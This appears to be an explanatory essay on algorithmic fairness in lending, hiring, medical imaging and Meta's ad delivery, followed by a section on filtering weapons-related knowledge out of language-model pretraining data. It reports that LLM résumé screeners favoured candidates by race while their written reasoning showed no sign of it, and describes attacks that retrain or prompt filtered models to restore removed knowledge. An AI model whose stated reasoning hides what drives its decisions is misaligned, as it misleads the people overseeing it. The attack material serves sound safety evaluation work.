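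A stricter rule would allow only approved inputs. When Gillis restricted the lender to a few traditional inputs, including income, debt-to-income ratio and the features of the loan, its predictions became less accurate. The loss of accuracy can hurt the people the rule was meant to help. About 11% of American adults had no credit record in 2010, and another 8.3% had records too thin or too old to score. Black and Hispanic adults were more likely than others to lack a score. A lender might be able to approve some of these people based on their rent or utility payments, but not if the rule allows only traditional credit data.

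### Ranking people without knowing their group

As the college coaching example showed, deleting a group column can widen the gap between equally able groups. Deletion can also make a model worse at ranking people within a group when an input predicts the outcome differently in different groups. In Gillis's example, the number of children an applicant has predicts default among a lender's white applicants but not among others. Without race, the model has to give that number the same weight for everyone, and if most of the training data come from white applicants, the weight will mostly reflect the pattern among them.

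Suppose a college predicts applicants' success from their test scores and school grades. For 90% of applicants, success depends only on test scores, and for the other 10% it depends only on grades. Test scores and grades are unrelated to each other and follow the same bell curve in both groups, so once the group column is deleted, no model can infer from them which group an applicant belongs to.

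The best prediction without the protected attribute gives test scores a weight of 0.9 and grades a weight of 0.1. If the college admits the top 16% of applicants on this score, it takes the same fraction of each group, but the score is mostly noise for the smaller group, where its correlation with success is only 0.11. The students admitted from that group are on average only 0.17 standard deviations more successful than the group as a whole, compared with 1.52 if the college had ranked them by grades. Deleting the attribute makes almost no difference for the larger group.

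*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that a concern for fairness should affect only the decision that uses a prediction, not the prediction itself. A college that wants to admit more students from a disadvantaged group should train the most accurate model it can, with race included, and then set a lower threshold for that group. More accurate rankings will help it find the strongest applicants in each group, whatever mix of students it wants. In an example based on college admissions, Kleinberg and colleagues found that including race could improve both equity and efficiency.

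The argument assumes that the outcome is worth predicting. If biased teachers give some students low grades in college, a model trained with race will learn to predict those low grades, and more accurate predictions will reproduce the bias. The argument also assumes that the college may lawfully use race in both the model and the threshold.

Deleting an attribute can also make individual results less predictable. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) retrained ranking models on random resamples of the same data to measure how much each applicant's rank depended on chance. The rankings were unstable under every policy tested, with at most 9% of applicants consistently in the top 20%. Removing race made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants.

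*Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) instead proposes collecting more data about individuals in disadvantaged groups. This could help where a model misjudges people because the usual measures describe them poorly. In the earlier example, it could mean recording who had been coached. However, the extra data costs money to collect and could contain new proxies.

### Proxies that people cannot see

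A reviewer can at least question a zip code in a list of inputs, but in other kinds of data the proxy for a protected attribute may be invisible. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee et al., 2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, which human experts can't do. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms.

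The researchers found no ordinary explanation for the networks' ability to predict race. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, while the pattern of disease and breast density each reached 0.61. The networks could also recover race from many parts of the body, and from images filtered to remove coarse or fine detail. A hospital therefore can't remove race by cropping the images or deleting a field from the patient's file. The study shows that race is available to diagnostic models, but not that they use it. If a model did use it, a radiologist looking at the same image couldn't tell.

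Employers have long removed names from job applications to prevent bias, and a company could do the same before a language model screens them. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested several commercial and open-weight models as résumé screeners. Simple instructions not to discriminate had seemed to work in earlier, artificial tests. With added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The differences favored Black over white candidates and women over men.

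Removing names would not be enough to keep race from influencing the models' decisions, because the models also responded to hints such as a candidate's college affiliations. The reasoning the models wrote before deciding showed no sign of this influence, so an employer who checked the anonymized résumés and read this reasoning could have concluded that race played no part.

Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing the models' internal activity. They found the directions in it that corresponded to race and gender and neutralized them each time a model ran, an approach related to the linear erasure in *LEACE*. This reduced the differences to below 2.5% in every case, with little loss of general ability. But to find those directions, they needed examples that varied in race and gender.

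### The case for input rules

Deletion still has an advantage, which is that it is easy to verify. A company can prove that a column was absent from a model's training data, whereas a loan officer who has met an applicant can't prove that race had no influence on the decision, and may not even know. A regulator can check the company's claim from records of the inputs. Gillis grants this point, although she thinks inputs are the wrong thing to check. Rules about outcomes need an agreed measure of fairness, which courts and researchers don't have.

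An input rule also forbids the most deliberate form of discrimination, in which a lender charges everyone in a group a higher price and defends it as accurate. A lender who still wants to discriminate has to use proxies, which may be less precise, and searching for them can leave evidence. The rule gives less protection when the other inputs predict the attribute well.

Some people also hold that how a decision is made matters in itself. Sapiezynski and colleagues call this procedural fairness, as opposed to distributive fairness, which concerns who ends up with what. On the procedural view, an applicant has a complaint if a bank counts her sex against her, even if doing so doesn't change her final price. Gillis replies that if the model can reconstruct the attribute, deleting it may not give the applicant even a fair procedure. This reply is strong when the retained data predict the attribute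 well and the model has a reason to use it, and much weaker otherwise.

People's sense of whether a procedure is fair may also be a poor guide to its effects. Sapiezynski and colleagues cite research in which people could judge whether a feature was relevant or intrusive but tended to misjudge how it would affect outcomes. A feature can therefore seem fair to every reviewer and still carry much of the information they wanted to exclude.

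Input rules have appealed to regulators because they are simple. In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed letting companies defend a model by showing that its inputs were not close substitutes for protected attributes. Sapiezynski and colleagues objected that essentially the same approach had produced Special Ad Audiences. The department dropped the provision from its final rule in 2020.

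Not collecting a protected attribute is riskier than not training on it because, as *Race-Aware Algorithms* points out, discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect. A developer can withhold the attribute from the model but keep it in a separate file to audit the results. However, scholars disagree about whether using the attribute to correct the model would itself count as intentional discrimination.

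### Testing each input

A stricter input rule would examine every feature, not just the protected attribute. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, propose such a rule, the Input Accountability Test, based on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the US employment discrimination law. The test is meant to stop a model from systematically penalizing members of a protected group who are qualified on the "target", the paper's term for the characteristic that legitimately matters.

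Suppose an employer needs strong workers but measures height, because it is easier to observe. The test splits height into the part that strength explains and the part left over:

Height = a + b × Strength + remainder

The employer then checks whether the remainder is correlated with sex. If men are taller than women of equal strength, the remainder is correlated with sex and the employer may not use height, because a woman would otherwise lose out to a man no stronger than she is. If men and women of equal strength were equally tall, the employer could use height, even if men were stronger on average and got most of the jobs.

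The test therefore permits unequal outcomes when they come from differences in the target itself. Bartlett and colleagues intend this, arguing that rules aimed at outcomes may encourage illegitimate discrimination or require corrections that courts would probably reject. They also reject accuracy as a sufficient defense. For example, height might improve predictions of strength among all applicants and still fail the test because it penalizes women who are strong enough.

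Gillis doubts that a lender could work under such a rule, because even traditional credit variables such as income would probably fail the test. Most borrowers in any group repay, so whether someone repaid reveals little about their income. If one group earns more than another on average, most of the difference will remain after accounting for repayment, and income will fail. A lender that dropped every such variable might have to offer everyone the same price. Some safe borrowers would then pay more, and the lender might turn away risky applicants whom it could have served at a higher rate.

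In earlier work, Bartlett and colleagues suggested a more permissive standard for loans, based on an economic model of how people repay debt. A variable correlated with a protected attribute would be acceptable to the extent that it measured something in that model, such as income, wealth, debt or regular expenses. Gillis objects that lenders often can't observe wealth and have to infer it from other data, which reintroduces the proxies. The model might also omit influences on repayment. For example, research on small loans in developing countries suggests that people may default less when they repay in public, because their reputation is at stake.

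Both standards need a reliable measure of the target. An employer can test how much a worker can lift, but a lender sees repayment only from the people it lent to. If past lenders turned down qualified applicants from one group, the data have no repayment records for those applicants, and the test leaves them out of the qualified group it is supposed to protect.

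## Constraining the decisions instead

The alternative is to leave the inputs alone and set a rule for the decisions. A bank that does this doesn't have to work out which columns are proxies for race, because it measures the result directly. But it needs to know the race of at least a sample of applicants. A bank that has deleted race from all its records must estimate it before using any of these methods.

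### Separate thresholds

The simplest constraint changes who gets a loan at a given score. Suppose the score is the bank's estimate, in percent, of an applicant's chance of repaying, and the bank lends to everyone who scores at least 70. It has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In group 1, 740 people score 70 or more. That includes 640 of the 800 who would repay, so 80% of reliable applicants get a loan. Group 2 looks like this:

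| Score in group 2 | Applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | 360 | 300 |
| 60 to 69 | 160 | 100 |
| Below 60 | 480 | 100 |

Only 300 of the 500 reliable applicants in group 2 (60%) get a loan. If the bank lowers the cut-off for group 2 to 60, it approves 400 of these reliable applicants (80%). This matches the rate for group 1, as Hardt and colleagues' proposed rule requires. The change adds 160 loans, of which 60 go bad. If the bank breaks even when 70% of borrowers repay, it loses money on the added loans as a whole.

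Approval rates remain unequal, at 74% for group 1 and 52% for group 2. A rule requiring equal approval rates would make the bank approve another 220 people from group 2, of whom at most 100 would repay. The data can't determine which of these rules to use.

The bank could also satisfy the first rule by raising the cut-off for group 1 until only 60% of its reliable applicants got loans. That would deny loans to another 160 people who would have repaid, without benefiting group 2. Researchers call this leveling down, and a rule that only compares groups permits it.

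With separate thresholds, two people who both score 65 get different decisions because they belong to different groups, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on disparate treatment.

### Putting the rule into training

A developer can instead build the constraint into the model. Ordinary training minimizes prediction error. A fairness term adds a penalty for the gap between groups:

Loss = prediction error + λ × |average score in group 1 − average score in group 2|

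The developer chooses λ. At zero, the gap has no effect on training, and as λ rises, the model loses more accuracy in exchange for a smaller gap. Training requires each past borrower's group to calculate the penalty, but the finished model can run without that information.

A model that must close the gap between groups without access to the group attribute may use proxies instead. In the earlier postcode example, 90% of each group lives in its own postcode. If income differences put group 1's average score 8 points above group 2's, the model can close the gap by adding 10 points for everyone in postcode 2. Group 2 gains 9 points on average and group 1 gains 1, so the averages match. But the tenth of group 1 who live in postcode 2 also get the 10 points, and the tenth of group 2 who live in postcode 1 get none. With access to the group attribute, the bank could have added 8 points for everyone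 in group 2 and avoided both errors. Hiding the attribute at decision time can therefore replace an open adjustment with a less accurate one that infers group membership from proxies.

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, propose a method that avoids relying on proxies, called train-then-mask. It has three steps:

1. Train the most accurate model possible with the protected attribute included.
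2. When scoring people, give everyone the same value of that attribute, for example by treating every applicant as a member of group 1.
3. Add a constant to all the scores, chosen to make the decisions as accurate as possible on data kept aside from training.

The first step matters because when the group column is included in training, postcode isn't needed as a substitute for it. In the original postcode example, deleting the group column left a gap of 12.8 points, while train-then-mask gives everyone the same score, so the gap is zero.

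Ghili and colleagues define fairness by two conditions. First, people who differ only in their group must get the same score, which rules out explicit discrimination. Second, within a group, the model must not reverse the most accurate unrestricted model's ranking or give different scores to people whom that model scores equally. Breaking the second condition is a sign that the model is using proxies. In the postcode example, deleting the group column breaks this condition because the model then scores members of the same group differently by postcode.

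They prove that if a model is "separable", train-then-mask meets both conditions and is the most accurate method that does. A model is separable if it combines the unprotected features into a single number in the same way for everyone, and a higher number always raises the score. Logistic regression without interactions between group and other features is separable. A model in which the number of children predicts default only among white applicants is not, and masking group membership would apply one group's pattern to everyone.

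Masking can also cause harm when the attribute was correcting a distortion. In the college example, a model trained with the group column subtracts the 10 points that coaching added to one group's test scores. Masking removes the subtraction, so the coached group comes out 10 points ahead, compared with 8 after ordinary deletion. Masking suits cases where the developer wants to remove the attribute's own effect, such as past lenders' bias against a group.

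### Choosing among equally good models

Models that predict repayment about equally well can still approve different people. A bank can train many models with different features and settings. It can then discard any that are too inaccurate and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. The bank needs to know each applicant's group to compare the models, but the model it chooses need not use that information.

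US law has encouraged such searches. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual three steps of a disparate impact case. First, the plaintiff shows that a neutral practice produced unequal outcomes for a protected group. The lender can then show a business justification. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same business interest. A lender that has already looked for such an alternative is better able to defend itself.

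For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about US lenders' practices. Every interviewee at a regulated institution described a dedicated fair lending team. Lenders typically sort models by risk and most thoroughly check those that most directly affect customers. They review the inputs for protected attributes and obvious proxies, and some also measure how strongly each input correlates with a protected attribute. Lenders commonly use deletion and outcome tests together, but their methods of searching for less discriminatory models vary widely.

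With 500 applicants in each group, chance alone can easily move a measured gap in approval rates by 3 percentage points. The model with the smallest measured gap out of fifty was probably helped by chance, so the bank should measure its gap again on new applicants.

| Method | What the developer needs group membership for | Is each applicant's group needed at the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | Setting the cut-offs | Yes |
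| Fairness term | Calculating the penalty during training | No |
| Train-then-mask | Training the full model | No |
| Search for a less discriminatory model | Comparing finished models | No |

A developer who has no data on the attribute can estimate it, but errors in the estimate hide part of the gap. If the estimate is right for 90% of people in each of two equally sized groups, and the errors are unrelated to the outcome, a true gap of 10 points will look like 8. The bank could then appear to meet its target when the true gap is still too large.

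### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta has tried both strategies on the same problem. It first deleted protected attributes from the inputs to its Special Ad Audiences tool, but the audiences were nearly as skewed as before. In June 2022 the US government sued, alleging that Meta's housing ad system discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. Meta denied liability but settled. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, it paid $115,054, which was then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act.

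The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of that year and to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to constrain who sees the ads. The agreement still relied partly on deleting inputs, since Meta couldn't offer housing advertisers targeting options that describe protected groups. Meta (2023) announced the system in January, after more than a year of work with the Justice Department and the Department of Housing and Urban Development.

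"Variance" here has a special meaning, unrelated to the statistical variance in the surviving-share formula. It compares two distributions. One is the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, with each person weighted by the number of ads they saw. The other is the distribution of the ad's own impressions, or showings. For gender or race, add up the differences between the groups' shares and halve the total:

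Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how variance is calculated. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. A tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience.

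VRS moves them by changing bids. Each time Meta can show someone an ad, it holds an auction in which each ad's value is

Advertiser's bid × estimated chance that the person acts on the ad + ad quality score

VRS raises or lowers the bid by multiplying it. Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 10, a 2% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.05. Its value is 0.25, so it loses to an ad with a value of 0.28. If VRS raises the bid by a fifth, the housing ad's value becomes 0.29 and it wins. VRS keeps measuring the variance and adjusting the bids as the ad runs.

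The part of VRS that chooses the direction receives the latest variance measurement and an embedding of the user, but not the user's race or gender. It still has to learn which users to favor to bring the groups' shares into line. Presumably it can do so because the embedding partly reveals their group. If so, Meta's constraint depends on the same kind of reconstruction that made its deletion of inputs ineffective.

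Meta also has to measure the variance. It takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and zip code with a standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It then adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy. The parties agreed on targets, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out in a letter to the court. They rose in stages to these final levels, due by December 31, 2023:

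| Variance limit | Housing ads over 1,000 impressions that must meet it | All housing ads with at least 300 impressions that must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, at most 10% | 91.7% | 90.2% |
| Gender, at most 5% | 84.5% | 78.3% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 61.0% | 56.8% |

An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked compliance every four months. Meta paid Guidehouse and supplied the totals that the firm used to recalculate the variances. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information about costs.

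### What an independent test found

Imana and colleagues ran such test ads themselves, buying pairs of identical ads and declaring one of each pair to be a housing ad, which should switch VRS on. Leaving a real housing ad undeclared would have broken Meta's rules, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. Each audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by race and gender. The researchers chose Black and white voters from different parts of the state so that they could infer recipients' race from Meta's location reports. With six ads, two attributes and three repetitions, they ran 36 pairs.

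VRS succeeded by the settlement's measure. It reduced the variance by race from above 10% in all 18 comparisons to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender had less room to improve because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that ran with VRS. This method almost guarantees that those ads look closer to the target. But the estimate, 42% Black and 58% white, was very close to the 43% and 57% they got separately from the number of uploaded voters whom Meta had matched to accounts. The method is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

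However, ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12.02% more to reach 1,000 people. For the hair product, which Meta's system tended to show to Black women, four of the six pairs showed leveling down, meaning that both groups saw the ad less with VRS on, including the group it was meant to benefit.

Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. To compare the categories, the researchers labeled the hair-product ad as a housing, job and credit ad in turn. Black users received 43% to 44% of its impressions when it was labeled a housing ad and 55% to 60% when it was labeled a credit or job ad, not far from the 60% to 65% they received without VRS.

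#### Gaps in the settlement's terms

The settlement measures variance by impressions rather than people, so an algorithm that showed an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have zero variance if the eligible audience were balanced. It also counts every ad equally, whatever its size. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect from 32,867 political ads, assuming that spending on housing ads follows a similar pattern. The race target lets 19% of larger ads miss the 10% limit. If those were the biggest 19%, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions. The researchers say the terms would allow Meta to exploit this, but they don't claim that it did.

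They propose measuring the number of people reached, setting separate targets for small and large ads, and requiring that total delivery not fall. That requirement would rule out most leveling down.

They also tested a simpler constraint by splitting one $20 campaign into four $5 campaigns, aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Across 36 comparisons with VRS, splitting the budget usually reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, since some groups cost more to reach, and the researchers don't offer this as a finished solution. But the comparisons show that VRS's lower reach and higher cost per person came at least partly from Meta's design.

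Budget-splitting is also much easier to understand than a hidden bid multiplier, but it uses the protected attribute more openly. Someone has to sort users by race and gender before showing them the ad. The researchers suggest Meta could do this for advertisers with the estimates it already makes for VRS. A court might be less comfortable with separate campaigns for each race than with a system that only measures totals.

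#### After court oversight

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* said court oversight would run through June 27, 2026. The settlement did not require Meta to keep VRS after that date. It is unclear whether Meta has kept it, and at what strength. The weak results for job and credit ads are a reason not to assume a voluntary version would meet the old targets.

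Deletion has been easier to maintain. According to Meta's developer documentation, housing, job and financial ads must generally use an age range of 18 to 65 and over, with gender set to "all". These limits apply to the audience an advertiser may choose, but the lawsuit also concerned what Meta's algorithms did afterwards.

### The legal conflict

US lenders have long faced two legal duties that are in tension. The ban on disparate treatment discourages them from using race in a decision, while the ban on unjustified disparate impact requires them to know how their decisions affect each race. Separate thresholds for each race help lenders meet the second duty but risk violating the first. Searching for a less discriminatory model fits both duties better, because lenders use race to choose the model but not to score applicants.

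The federal government has now acted against the second duty. In April 2025 an executive order directed agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact rules. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 the regulation had recognized an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate. The new version, in force since July 21, 2026, states that the Act contains no such test.

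The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, explains that a neutral criterion still breaks the rule if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to help or harm a protected group. This resembles the intentional account of proxies that Hellman describes. If a bank deletes race from its data and trains a model that reconstructs it from other columns, the bank would probably not be liable under the new Regulation B, provided nobody intended that result.

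The bank could still be liable under other laws. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate impact claims. Many state laws may also apply to credit cards, car loans and personal loans. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. A national lender may therefore have to keep testing outcomes for the states that require it.

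The rule may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn it, arguing among other things that it conflicts with the Act. Black and colleagues note that the CFPB's change doesn't settle what the Act means, and that courts have consistently found that the Act covers disparate impact.

The same rule restricted special purpose credit programs, one of the few lawful ways for a lender to treat groups differently. These programs let lenders offer credit to people who would otherwise struggle to get it, and eligibility could depend on race or sex. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide eligibility. A lower cut-off for one racial group, as in the threshold example, is now harder to defend, even in a program designed to help.

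European law sets different limits. Ghili and colleagues describe EU anti-discrimination law as forbidding direct or indirect use of protected attributes in several kinds of decision. But the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, wouldn't be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. This helps a developer audit a model or add a fairness term, but it doesn't by itself permit a bank to set a different cut-off for each ethnic group.

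### Should the law judge outcomes?

The case for judging outcomes is strongest when good proxies are available, because an outcome test doesn't depend on anyone finding them. People outside a company can also run one. Imana and colleagues measured VRS with the tools available to any advertiser, without seeing Meta's model or data. Outcome rules also seem to change what companies do when regulators examine those companies. Black and colleagues found that regulators' examinations were the main reason lenders did compliance work, and that lenders do a basic level of discrimination testing that is largely absent in other industries.

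Critics object that groups can differ in ways that legitimately matter, so unequal outcomes don't prove unfair treatment. They say pressure to equalize results pushes companies to judge people by their group. The 2025 executive order called disparate impact liability a threat to "meritocracy". The CFPB's main argument was the narrower one that the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't support an effects test.

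The first objection applies more to strict equality than to the legal test, which lets a lender keep an unequal practice if it has a good reason and no better alternative exists. But "better alternative" is vague when a lender can train thousands of models. As Gillis and colleagues describe it, the test doesn't specify how many models the lender must try, or how much accuracy it must give up to narrow the gap by a point.

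An outcome rule also needs a baseline, and the baseline can already be skewed. VRS compares an ad's delivery with the audience the advertiser chose, so if a landlord targets an area where white users account for 95% of impressions, and 95% of the ad's impressions go to white users, the variance is zero.

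## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data

Dangerous scientific knowledge is probably harder to reconstruct than race or sex, so removing the right documents removes most of the knowledge. But those documents are hard to find among the hundreds of millions of unlabeled documents in a pretraining collection.

### The steps of a filter

O'Brien and colleagues documented a complete filter for biology related to weapons. It has seven steps.

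1. Define the forget domain and the retain domain. The researchers took both from WMDP, a collection of papers and exam questions that serves as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The forget domain was 24,453 papers on topics such as dual-use virology. The retain domain included 66,360 papers on general biology.
2. Screen every document for keywords. A language model extracted technical terms from the forget papers, and the researchers kept 6,178 that were rare in other biology papers. A document containing two or more of them went on to the next step. About 92% of the pretraining documents did not, and stayed in the collection without further checks.
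3. Pass the flagged documents to a classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labeled examples. Most of the expert-labeled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had another model rewrite some as lectures, articles and exams. This helps the classifier recognize the same knowledge in other forms.
4. Set the threshold. The classifier estimates the probability that a passage belongs to the forget domain. O'Brien and colleagues removed a document if any passage scored above 0.0105, or about 1%.
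5. Replace the removed text, so that the filtered and unfiltered models train on the same amount. In the last stage of training, the researchers used flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, which kept the proportion of science about the same.
6. Train a new model from scratch.
7. Test it on both domains, and compare it with a model trained on the unfiltered text.

The keyword screen flagged 98% of the forget-domain documents in a labeled test set, but between 42% and 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The harmless share is probably higher on ordinary web pages. The keywords flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million. The classifier rated only about one in nine of these as more likely than not to belong to the forget domain, so the filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents with the classifier's threshold at 0.5.

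The researchers chose the much lower threshold because they preferred removing harmless text to missing dangerous text. Their filter removed an encyclopedia entry about a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic and a programmer's question about protecting source code. They didn't measure the error rate on the pretraining collection itself, which would have required labeling a large sample by hand.

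### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last stage of 50 billion included more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked instructions. They trained one model on everything. For another, they removed every document the keywords flagged, without using the classifier, which took out 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of those in the last stage. For a third, they filtered the web pages by keywords alone but added the classifier in the last stage, where removals fell to 4.96%. For a fourth, they used both steps throughout. This filter required the most computation, but building and running it took only 0.83% as much as training the model.

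The researchers tested the forget domain with WMDP's 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology. The questions measure factual knowledge related to weapons, which is only part of what someone would need to make one. A model can also beat chance without reading the questions. Guessing among the four options scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the answer options.

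The researchers therefore removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly in this way. They also built a second test that presents each answer option separately. The model calculates how probable each answer is, and the most probable one counts as its choice.

| Filter | Multiple choice, shortcuts removed | Answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
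| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords, with the classifier added in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

On the second test, all the filtered models score close to chance. On multiple choice, they still score about 10 points above chance, which could reflect either remaining knowledge or remaining shortcuts. The shortcuts clearly matter, since the third model scored 57% on the 405 questions the researchers removed. The original benchmark would therefore have made it look considerably more knowledgeable.

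A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed practice questions along with the biology. To check, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and the third model extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both scores rose by about 2 points and the gap stayed the same, which suggests that the filtered model lacked the knowledge.

The keyword-only filter lowered general knowledge scores by 1.7 points, but adding the classifier in the last stage avoided nearly all of that loss. Standard tests may not detect other losses, since the filters removed so much harmless text.

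### Trying to put the knowledge back

The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on the forget papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The longest attack they found in comparable earlier work ran for 3,000 steps, and most were far shorter. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best methods applied after pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues take this to mean that an attacker needs up to 10,000 steps to restore the knowledge that filtering removed.

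A second attack used only ordinary Wikipedia text. It quickly undid circuit breaking, the method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, but didn't change the filtered models' scores. This contrast is good evidence that filtering removed the knowledge instead of hiding it.

Circuit breaking resisted some prompt-based attacks better than filtering did. When the prompt included 16 example questions with correct answers, filtered models improved more than models with circuit breaking. Combining the two methods protected against this attack. The combination also protected against direct interference with the model's internal activity, which had been surprisingly effective against filtering on the multiple-choice test.

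O'Brien and colleagues tested how the models used facts supplied in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget domain, each meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. Filtered models used the abstracts well unless they also had circuit breaking. The researchers suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by giving trusted users a model connected to a database of dual-use research, and everyone else the same model without the database.

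The researchers also tried teaching the models false facts. They had a language model write two altered versions of the forget papers, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with radical changes. They mixed these papers into the last stage of training, expecting that a model trained on false facts would be harder to correct than one that only lacked the knowledge. The false papers slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test, but they often raised the filtered models' scores on other tests. The researchers suspect that even false biology familiarized the models with the vocabulary, which helped them guess. They also suspect that the false claims weren't coherent across papers because each paper was altered separately.

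### What "33% relative" means

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, ran a similar experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported that it reduced a model's harmful knowledge by "33% relative" to chance. The model's accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, they compared only the parts above 25%:

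(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model lost 33% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. This is a reasonable way to report the result, because a model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing, but it makes a drop of 2.9 percentage points sound large. Each score also has an uncertainty of 0.4 points, so a loss of about 28% to 39% would fit the data.

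By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' third model lost 50% of its advantage on multiple choice and 84% when answers were scored separately. The comparison is rough, since the two teams used different questions, models and filters. Chen and colleagues also don't report removing questions with shortcuts. If some of the 8.7 points came from shortcuts, their filter removed more than 33% of the real knowledge.

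Their experiment is more informative about classifiers. They had no labeled documents, so they asked language models to write harmful and harmless ones, then compared several classifiers on these. One method, which needs no definition of harm, trains a second model on harmful text and flags any document that this model predicts much better than an ordinary model does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what to flag, performed best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.94.

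Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the researchers used the small classifier to flag documents and Sonnet to check them. This two-step filter failed, and the model trained on its output did slightly better on the weapons questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. The small classifier alone gave the 33% result, with no significant loss on tests of prose, code, mathematics, natural science and general knowledge. Real pretraining documents probably differ from the artificial ones the researchers had used to compare classifiers, so a developer should judge a filter by testing the model trained on its output.

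### Removing words instead of documents

An article on indoor farming may contain one sentence about food poisoning. A document filter has to keep or remove the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

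The researchers first had to label tokens as medical or not. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which people can name. About 600 features in one of Google's Gemma models corresponded to medical subjects. The researchers labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to related neighboring tokens, to cover all of "insert the catheter" instead of just the last word. Labeling the whole collection this way would have taken too much computation, so they trained a small classifier to imitate the labels. It uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" can be a medical or a computing term.

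A developer can then mask the medical tokens or remove them. If they are masked, the model still reads them as context but isn't trained to predict them. This keeps sentences intact, but the model may learn something about medicine from the context. Removal prevents this by replacing each token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it, but leaves gaps in the text.

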